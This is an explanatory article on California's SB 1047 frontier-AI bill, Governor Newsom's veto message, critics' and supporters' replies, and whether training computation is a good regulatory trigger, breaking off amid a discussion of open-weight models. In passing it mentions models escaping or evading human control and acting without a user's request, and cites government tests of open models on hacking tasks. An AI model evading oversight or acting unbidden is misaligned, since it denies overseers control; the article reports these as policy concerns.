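# Newsom's SB 1047 veto message and his later record on AI bills

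## What SB 1047 required and how it reached the governor

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill about the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February of that year. It would have required the companies that build such models to take precautions against disasters on the scale of a mass-casualty weapon or a crippling attack on critical infrastructure. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them. He has since signed or vetoed many other AI bills. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote, on frontier models (general-purpose models trained with very large amounts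 of computation).

Other states had begun to regulate AI before 2024, mostly by addressing its effects on people. Utah required some AI systems to disclose that they were synthetic, and Colorado required developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) distinguished SB 1047 from these efforts because the bill focused mainly on the developers of the models.

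### How a California bill becomes law

A bill must pass the 80-seat Assembly and the 40-seat Senate. If the second house changes the text, the first must approve the changes in a concurrence vote. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law without his signature. He normally has twelve days to decide, but the state constitution gives him until 30 September, or about thirty days, for bills that reach him at the end of a two-year session, as SB 1047 did.

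The governor vetoes a bill by returning it to the house where it started, with a letter of objections called the veto message. When he approves a bill, he may attach a signing message to explain himself or ask for a follow-up bill, but this is optional and has no legal force. Newsom's vetoes therefore come with reasons while many of his signatures do not, and any comparison of his decisions has to allow for that. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but has not done so since 1979. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill as failed, although the page's last entry has the Senate still formally considering the veto.

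### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have qualified if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, as it processes data. The total number of operations measures how much computing the training took. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26. Real training runs get perhaps 40 percent of the peak, and at that rate 25,000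 chips would take a little under four months.

A training run of 10^26 operations uses roughly 70 million chip-hours, which costs more than $100 million if chips rent for more than about $1.45 an hour. If prices fell below that, a developer could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and the bill still would not cover it, because the training would cost too little.

Probably no model available when the bill passed would have met the test. A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two fifths of the threshold. OpenAI did not publish a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it lower, at around 2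 × 10^25. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes the bill's aim as guarding against models "not yet known to exist". Outside estimates put Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, well above the threshold.

A separate rule dealt with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. The original developer kept some responsibility for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less computation. Oddly, the clause on lighter fine-tuning also refers to a cost above $10 million, so, read literally, a model fine-tuned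 for $10 million or less fits neither definition. The original developer's tests still had to cover the risks of later modification.

The bill would have required the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, to reset both computation thresholds every year from 2027, based on technical developments and on which models posed significant risk. The dollar amounts would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

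### Critical harm

The duties all related to "critical harm", which a covered model or its derivative had to cause or "materially enable". The text listed these kinds:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
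- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the model had not materially contributed. It therefore left out most of what people meant by AI harm in 2024, such as biased hiring tools or faked images, unless the damage was catastrophic.

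### What developers had to do

Several duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Developers of open models, such as Meta, publish the weights for anyone to download. The final text did not require them to switch off copies running on other people's machines.

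The central document was a written safety and security protocol in which the developer had to set out its safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to review it every year, publish a redacted version, and give the state's Attorney General the full version on request.

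Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This was the bill's most demanding provision, because a company could meet every publication requirement and still be unable to release its model.

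SB 1047 required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted audit report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Each counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

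The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to record the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess what the customer intended, and be able to shut the customer's work down.

### Enforcement and new public bodies

Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and employers could not stop them or retaliate. This protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. It was the only part of the bill that applied regardless of model size, so it also covered warnings about models below the size threshold.

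Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over violations. The largest penalties applied only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. These were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so having a weaker protocol than its peers could count against it.

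The bill set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including specialists in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety as well as people from industry and the open-source community. The board had to approve the agency's regulations on thresholds and audits. Newsom would have had considerable influence over it, since the governor appointed five of the nine members and could appoint the executive officer. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and smaller firms access to the kind of hardware that large companies own. That part would have taken effect only once the legislature had funded it.

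### The August amendments and the votes

An early version of the bill was stricter. Wiener announced changes on 15 August 2024, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee. Several of them addressed objections that Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, had sent him in July.

| Subject | Before the August changes | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
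| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury, a crime | No criminal penalty |
| Civil penalties | Available before any harm | Mostly limited to actual harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No minimum cost | Minimum cost of $10 million |

The most important amendment was probably the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." To critics, reasonable assurance sounded like a promise about results that nobody could yet make, whereas reasonable care is a familiar standard in negligence law, based on how a sensible developer would behave. The amendments still kept the size trigger, the audits and the ban on risky releases.

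The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, gives the Assembly vote on 28 August as 48 to 16, but the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) and Fortune (2024) reported 41 to 9. The bill needed a bare majority of 41, so reporters most likely took the tally when it passed, before other members had added their votes.

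The California State Assembly record shows that the vote did not split neatly along party lines. Seven Democrats voted no, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley, and two Republicans voted yes. Another 13 of the 77 members present did not vote. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposition there had grown from one senator to nine over the summer, even as the bill became milder. CalMatters lists 15 minutes on the bill at the end on the Assembly floor and two in the Senate.

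### Supporters, opponents and the governor

Wiener presented the bill as a modest step. According to CalMatters (2024), he said it would write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other world leaders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, backed it because they thought the risks too serious to leave to voluntary promises. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was among its sponsors. Musk also supported it, arguing that governments regulate other products that could endanger the public, although he called the decision tough.

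Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain. The Los Angeles Times counted Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which slightly overstates the company's position.

Most large developers opposed the bill. CalMatters reported that Meta said after the vote that the bill would stifle AI development in California, hurt jobs and break with the state's tradition of open-source innovation. The open-source complaint had some merit even after the amendments, because a company that published its model's weights still had to consider what others might do with them. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules on national-security risks and that a state law could push engineers out of California.

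Prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed the bill. Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored harms already visible, such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, thought lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Of all the objections, his was the closest to the one Newsom eventually gave.

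Newsom said little about the bill until 17 September, when he appeared with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference in San Francisco. He said he wanted rules that supported risk-taking without permitting recklessness, and he worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, much as Lofgren had, and told the audience, "I can't solve for everything." He did not announce a decision at the event. He vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before the deadline.

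## What the veto message argues

In a letter to the Senate of a little over 700 words, Newsom (2024) objected to how SB 1047 selected the models it regulated and questioned whether enough evidence supported the bill. He did not object to any of its particular duties, including the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases, and he mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when summarising the bill.

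### The text of the message

Newsom opened by saying that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He praised other AI bills from that year, which dealt with current risks such as deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. He then described the dispute over SB 1047 as being about whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the computation used to develop it, or on a system's "actual risks" regardless of either.

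Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He did not name such a model. The same sentence ends with a warning that the bill might curtail innovation that benefits the public. His only other mention of harm to innovation is a phrase near the end about not thwarting the technology's promise. He did not mention open-source developers, although he had publicly voiced concern about them twelve days earlier.

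He next objected that the bill did not consider how people used a system, including whether they used it in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not define these terms, but in ordinary usage they would include a power grid, a hiring decision and medical records, respectively. He wrote that SB 1047 instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system was involved.

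He also refused to accept a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase he did not explain. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), a press release from the same day, is slightly clearer. It named three people who would help the state produce such an analysis: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They were to study frontier models, their capabilities and the risks that follow. So Newsom presumably wanted a measured account of what advanced models can do and how fast that is changing. His choice of frontier models as the subject is a little odd, since he had just criticised the bill for singling them out.

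In much of the letter, Newsom agrees with Wiener. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He rejected the view, close to OpenAI's objection to the bill, that states have no role in addressing national-security risks. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. He therefore endorsed the core of SB 1047, whose central duty was a written safety protocol.

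### Dangerous small models and high-risk uses

The veto message's complaints about small models and about uses concern different harms. If a model that cost a million dollars to train could help someone kill thousands of people, a law meant to prevent mass casualties should cover it. Lawmakers could lower the size threshold or replace it with a test of what models can do. Either way, the duties would still fall on developers, mostly before release.

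High-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data mostly raise other problems, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. A law about these problems would apply to the employer or hospital as well as the developer, possibly long after a model's release. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a similar distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They use "downstream" safety to mean the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system where it operates, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety covers concerns that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Newsom's letter moves from upstream to downstream concerns from one paragraph to the next.

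Three hypothetical systems illustrate this. The first is a frontier model that a company uses to correct spelling, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of about $280 million, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. The second is a small model that ranks job applicants, trained with 10^22 operations for about $14,000. The third is a specialised biology model that predicts how mutations change a virus, trained with 10^24 operations for about $1.4 million.

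| System | SB 1047 | Could the model help cause a catastrophe? | Newsom's criteria on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model correcting spelling | Applies | Possibly, through its other abilities | Meets none |
| Small model ranking job applicants | Does not apply | No | Meets two: critical decisions and sensitive data |
| Small biology model | Does not apply | Possibly | Probably meets none, unless a laboratory is a high-risk environment |

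The spelling example best fits Newsom's remark about basic functions, but it is a weaker objection to SB 1047 than it first seems. The bill attached its duties to the model, so a company that merely put the finished model into a spelling checker would not have had to write a safety protocol. The developer would have had to test the model because other customers could use it for other purposes, including much more harmful ones. Newsom's objection would be stronger against a $280 million model that could only spell, but there seems to be little reason to build one.

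Newsom's criteria cover the hiring model, which SB 1047 did not. That gap is a stronger reason to pass a law on hiring than to veto one on catastrophes, because the two laws can coexist. The California Legislature wrote in the bill that its duties added to those under other laws.

The biology model is the most awkward case for Newsom's argument. He used this kind of system to argue against a size threshold, but his own criteria on use would probably miss it too. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can know at that point which environment the model will run in, and a person who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to report the use. To cover this model, a law would need to require a test for dangerous abilities regardless of size. Newsom's phrase "actual risks" leaves room for such a test, but he did not describe one.

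### Does the size objection support a veto?

If Newsom was right that some small models are as dangerous as the largest ones, SB 1047 covered too little. By itself, that is a reason to widen the bill or pass a second one on small models, rather than to leave large models unregulated, which does nothing about the small ones.

That point alone did not justify a veto. Newsom's additional reason was that the bill could create a false sense of security. If the public or the legislature relaxed after SB 1047 passed, and small models turned out to be the main danger, the state might end up worse off than with no law. But he gave no evidence that people would react this way, and the bill's supporters were hardly treating it as the only AI safety law California would need.

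The message's worry about innovation conflicts with its criticism of the bill's size trigger. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that the trigger exempted startups, small businesses and academics. Removing it would subject many of them to the bill. Newsom could have avoided the conflict by proposing duties only for small models that tests showed to be dangerous, but someone would still have to run the tests, and small developers have less money to do it.

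Newsom also called for evidence and wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 had some provisions for this. The Government Operations Agency would have reset the computation thresholds each year, and it would have had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm. It would also have issued yearly guidance on developers' duties. Newsom cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, as an example of evidence-based work, but the bill already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

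The bill did have a gap, though, because the agency could not replace computation with another measure or lower the $100 million minimum. The bill would not have covered a cheap biology model, no matter how much evidence of danger the agency collected.

### Earlier arguments for regulating uses

By the time of the veto, others had published more developed versions of Andrew Ng's view that governments should regulate applications of AI. Six months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying the context. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To be sure that a model would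 not write phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

They applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of what a would-be terrorist asks is ordinary biology, and much of the difficulty is in obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. They concluded that the main defences, such as email scanners against phishing, belong outside the model. They also thought policymakers had settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

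Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has limits that people who later used it often left out. They allowed exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They were writing mainly about misuse by people, and said that the argument applied less strongly to accidents. It therefore applies less to models that do damage while acting largely on their own, which SB 1047 also covered. They also wanted independent third parties, somewhat like the bill's outside auditors, to lead the search for dangerous abilities, because developers have little incentive to find them.

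In a moderate reply in May, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) argued that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This seems right for the three invented systems. Testing the hiring model alone won't show whether an employer treats applicants fairly, but testing the biology model before release might be the last chance to control it.

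The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) turned the argument into a political position. Fortune (2024) described Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, as a particularly forceful opponent of SB 1047. The firm's fullest statement came after the veto, as a new presidential administration took office. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* compares AI with computers, saying that no single law governs how companies build computers, but a person who commits a crime with one is liable. In January 2026, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* repeated the case and added that rules on development are hard to define and soon become obsolete.

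Newsom's letter also emphasizes how models are used, but it only partly agrees with these arguments. If safety depends almost entirely on context, there is little point in calling one model more dangerous than another. Yet Newsom said that small models might be more dangerous than large ones, which assumes that a model itself can be dangerous. He also wanted mandatory safety protocols. The letter therefore gave advocates of regulating only uses less support than the veto did.

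### Replies from supporters of the bill

Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, summarised the governor's criticism as being that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" in his press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. JURIST's news report *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) also described both objections, with Newsom finding the bill "insufficiently broad" in one paragraph and "overly sweeping" in the next.

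Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" because scientists had helped write it. This appeals to their authority but does not quite answer a request for measurements. His complaint about timing is more persuasive. He said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while the legislature could still change the bill. Newsom could have asked for a test of capabilities, or for coverage of small models, any time between February and August. Wiener also welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California had a role.

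He also answered those who called the dangers hypothetical, telling KQED that people were already trying to do things like shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon, and that the question was whether large models should make this easier. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said that catastrophic threats might appear quickly. If so, waiting for a trajectory analysis carries its own risk, which Newsom did not discuss.

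The longest reply came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who went through the letter line by line on his blog thezvi. One of his two main objections was that Newsom could not have meant his criticism that the bill left out small models. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been more likely to veto the bill if it had covered more models, and suspected that lobbying or ambition explained the decision better. Kelsey Piper, a journalist he quotes, asked whether a single person in California believed the stated reason. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, noted that Nancy Pelosi had thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics just after he had criticised the bill for leaving small models out.

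The second objection does not depend on Newsom's motives. A sufficiently capable general model can do almost any task, and once it is available, people will use it for whatever it can do. A rule against a harmful use has little effect on terrorists or a hostile state, and nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Mowshowitz concluded that only the developer can act in time to prevent disasters on the scale that SB 1047 addressed. This is a good argument if models can add substantially to what terrorists or hostile states could do without them. Otherwise, defences elsewhere may be enough, as Narayanan and Kapoor believed.

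Mowshowitz also looked for evidence of harm to innovation in share prices. On 17 September, the day of Newsom's conference remarks, the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent. He found no visible movement in the shares of large technology companies that day or on the first trading day after the veto. This suggests that investors did not expect the bill to slow the whole industry. It is weak evidence about startups and open-source developers, whose prospects barely affect Nvidia's share price. The California Chamber of Commerce still thanked Newsom for the veto because it believed the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024), a point he had made in half a sentence.

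Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more diplomatic, calling the final bill imperfect but promising. He said its core was a requirement that companies produce serious safety policies, with some way of checking that they followed them. He welcomed what he took to be Newsom's agreement on this.

### The best case for the message

A rule can be both too narrow and too broad, so the letter is not necessarily contradictory, although Wiener's summary makes it sound that way. A speed camera that photographed every red car would miss most speeding drivers and catch some careful ones. Newsom can be read as arguing that a computation threshold similarly lets through dangerous small models and burdens harmless large ones because it measures the wrong thing. A governor must also accept or return a bill without amending it, so it is reasonable for him to list faults that would need different fixes.

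The journalist Timothy Lee offered a fuller defence the day after the veto in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He asked readers to imagine a legislator in 1984 who worries that criminals will use computer chips to detonate bombs or hide cameras in locker rooms, and so requires Intel to take reasonable care that its chips do not enable serious harm. Lee argued that this would be a mistake because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera, and the chip maker cannot know which. An AI model is also one component of a finished product. To judge the product, a regulator has to know whether it can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether people oversee its decisions.

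Lee was most convincing on open models. A developer cannot stop others from removing the safeguards on weights it has published, yet SB 1047 left the developer with some responsibility for the result. He thought Meta's lawyers might well have advised against releasing any model above the threshold. Although the bill did not ban such releases, it could have had nearly the same effect as a ban.

The comparison with chips is weaker where models contain expertise of their own, because a capable model, unlike a chip, might help its owner plan an attack. A reader commented under Lee's article that if AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it would make sense to control the components, as governments do with fissile material. The disagreement about models and uses therefore depends largely on how much danger a model adds before anyone builds a product around it. Newsom does not settle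 this in the letter, though he had asked for a study that might.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who approved of the veto and thought the bill attempted too much, warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom's criteria could lead to rules on uses that were far heavier than rules on a few models. Officials tend to define important uses very broadly, and Ball noted that "critical infrastructure" can include casinos and ballparks. He added that an earlier Newsom order already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz disagreed with Ball about the veto but shared his fear, and expected the burden to fall on the small firms and academics whom SB 1047 had exempted. Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

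### What the reasons predict

If Newsom gave his real reasons in the letter, they should help predict what he did with later bills. The table lists what each reason would lead us to expect and a result that would count against it.

| Reason in the message | What Newsom should do later | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Size is the wrong trigger | Reject laws that apply only above a threshold of cost or computation, or have them changed | He signs such a law, with nothing in it for small models |
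| Use determines risk | Sign bills on critical decisions, high-risk settings and sensitive data | He vetoes such bills, especially narrow ones |
| Rules need evidence | Wait for the expert analysis and favour bills that follow it | He acts before the analysis or against its findings |
| Regulation can curtail innovation | Veto costly duties and broad bans, and prefer lighter rules | He signs bills with heavy costs for developers or users |
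| Safety protocols and enforceable consequences are necessary | Sign a frontier law with both if Congress does not act | He vetoes every such law, or settles for voluntary promises |

The first row depends on how one reads the letter. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to cover only AI in high-risk environments that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. On that reading, any law on frontier models as such would contradict his position. The letter is less strict. Newsom faulted the bill for ignoring how AI is used, but he did not write that a law should consider only use. A law based on what models can do, whatever their size, would be consistent with the text. The law firm Perkins Coie similarly expected him to favour empirical assessments of risk over broad thresholds based on cost.

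A concern for innovation could explain nearly any veto, because almost every regulation burdens someone. It becomes a useful prediction only if Newsom rejects the more burdensome of two similar bills. The expectation about size is much harder to satisfy, because a bill either has a computation threshold or does not.

The most informative bills are those on which Newsom's reasons conflict. A bill on hiring software that is costly for businesses should appeal to him because it concerns critical decisions, but the burden on business should count against it. A bill on frontier models with mandatory protocols would provide safeguards he said were necessary, but if it used a computation threshold to decide which models to cover, he would have the same objection he raised to SB 1047.

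## Whether model size is a sound trigger

The strength of that objection depends on whether small models can be as dangerous as those above the threshold. Newsom wrote only that they "may emerge" as equally dangerous, which nobody could have disproved in 2024. Evidence from the two years since partly supports him. General-purpose models trained with far less than 10^26 operations now match older, larger ones within months, although they still trail the best models of their own time. There is much less evidence on specialised scientific models.

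### Why lawmakers count computation

A law on dangerous models has to say which developers must test for danger before anyone knows which models are dangerous. Lawmakers have therefore looked for something a developer can measure before testing, such as the number of operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since rescinded, set reporting duties at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25.

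Four months before the veto, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued for using training computation as a trigger. The argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as the computation used to train it rises. A model that makes fewer errors tends to be better at many tasks, including some that would help an attacker. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so the models' failures do more damage.

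Computation also has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training, because it has to budget for the chips. SB 1047 needed a measure available that early because its rules on theft and shutdown applied before training began, when there was no model to test. A company that rents out the chips can check the total without seeing the developer's code. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts most startups and university groups. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who used less computation to avoid the threshold would generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model.

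They called computation a crude proxy for what a model can do and a still cruder one for the risk to society. They recommended using it as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would face notification and testing, and the test results would help decide which safeguards the developer needed.

The exemption for smaller firms may not last, either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the end of 2028. If so, a fixed threshold would cover far more than the few giant projects lawmakers had in mind in 2024.

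### What weakens the link between size and ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, scores 146 and took a fifth as many operations. Epoch says a difference of 8 points is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 can also reason at length before it answers, so better training methods do not explain the whole gain.

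Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, the further training of a model that has already learned from general text, often by rewarding it for completing tasks. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run could help as much as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent of the main run's computation. Developers have since invested more in post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, so GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found the very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

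Distillation is another way to make a capable small model. A developer trains the small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Training a student with 30 billion weights on a trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of SB 1047's threshold, and the computation used to train the teacher would not count. The student probably wouldn't have counted as a derivative under the bill either, because it is a new model rather than a modified copy. However, the student usually gains only part of the teacher's ability, and somebody still has to train the teacher.

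A user can also make up for a smaller model by using more computation when running it. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The reduction must vary by task, because repeated attempts help most when it is easy to check whether one has worked, as with a computer program, and less when each check takes weeks in a laboratory. None of the rules that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes a duty based on computation at the time of use.

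Scaling laws describe models of a similar kind, so a chatbot and a protein model trained with the same number of operations may not be equally dangerous. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. SB 1047 had no lower threshold for biological models.

### Some models below the threshold

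The table compares several models with SB 1047's threshold. Epoch AI supplies the scores and most of the computation figures. It labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Share of 10^26 | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% | 150.0 |
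| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% | 146.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | 146.5 |
| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | February 2025 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2% | Not comparable |

The figure for GLM-5 comes from the rule of thumb used earlier for Llama 3.1. According to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion at a time, and it trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Six times 40 billion times 28.5 trillion is about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. At the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour, that much computation costs about $10 million, a tenth of SB 1047's $100 million minimum.

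Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth of the threshold compute, and perhaps an eighty-sixth of what Grok 4 used, yet the two scores are too close to say which model is better. Kimi came out six months after Grok 4, though, and by then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 153.7. If the compute estimate for GPT-5 is right, the bill has a bigger problem, because it would not have covered the flagship model of one of the world's leading AI companies. But the estimate is speculative and could easily be off by the 50 percent or so that would put GPT-5 over the threshold.

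Evo 2, a specialised model that predicts DNA sequences, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so they evidently thought misuse was possible. That possibility is a reason to test such models, but it does not show that Evo 2 is as dangerous as a leading general-purpose model.

### How quickly smaller models catch up

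Most of the evidence on catching up concerns open-weight models. These are only a rough stand-in for small models, since a company could publish the weights of a model of any size. But published estimates of open models' training compute are so far well below 10^26 operations, and outsiders can test these models freely.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the lag had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months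 through most of 2025. Cost is not a major obstacle to running these models, since a full attempt at such a simulation came to about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

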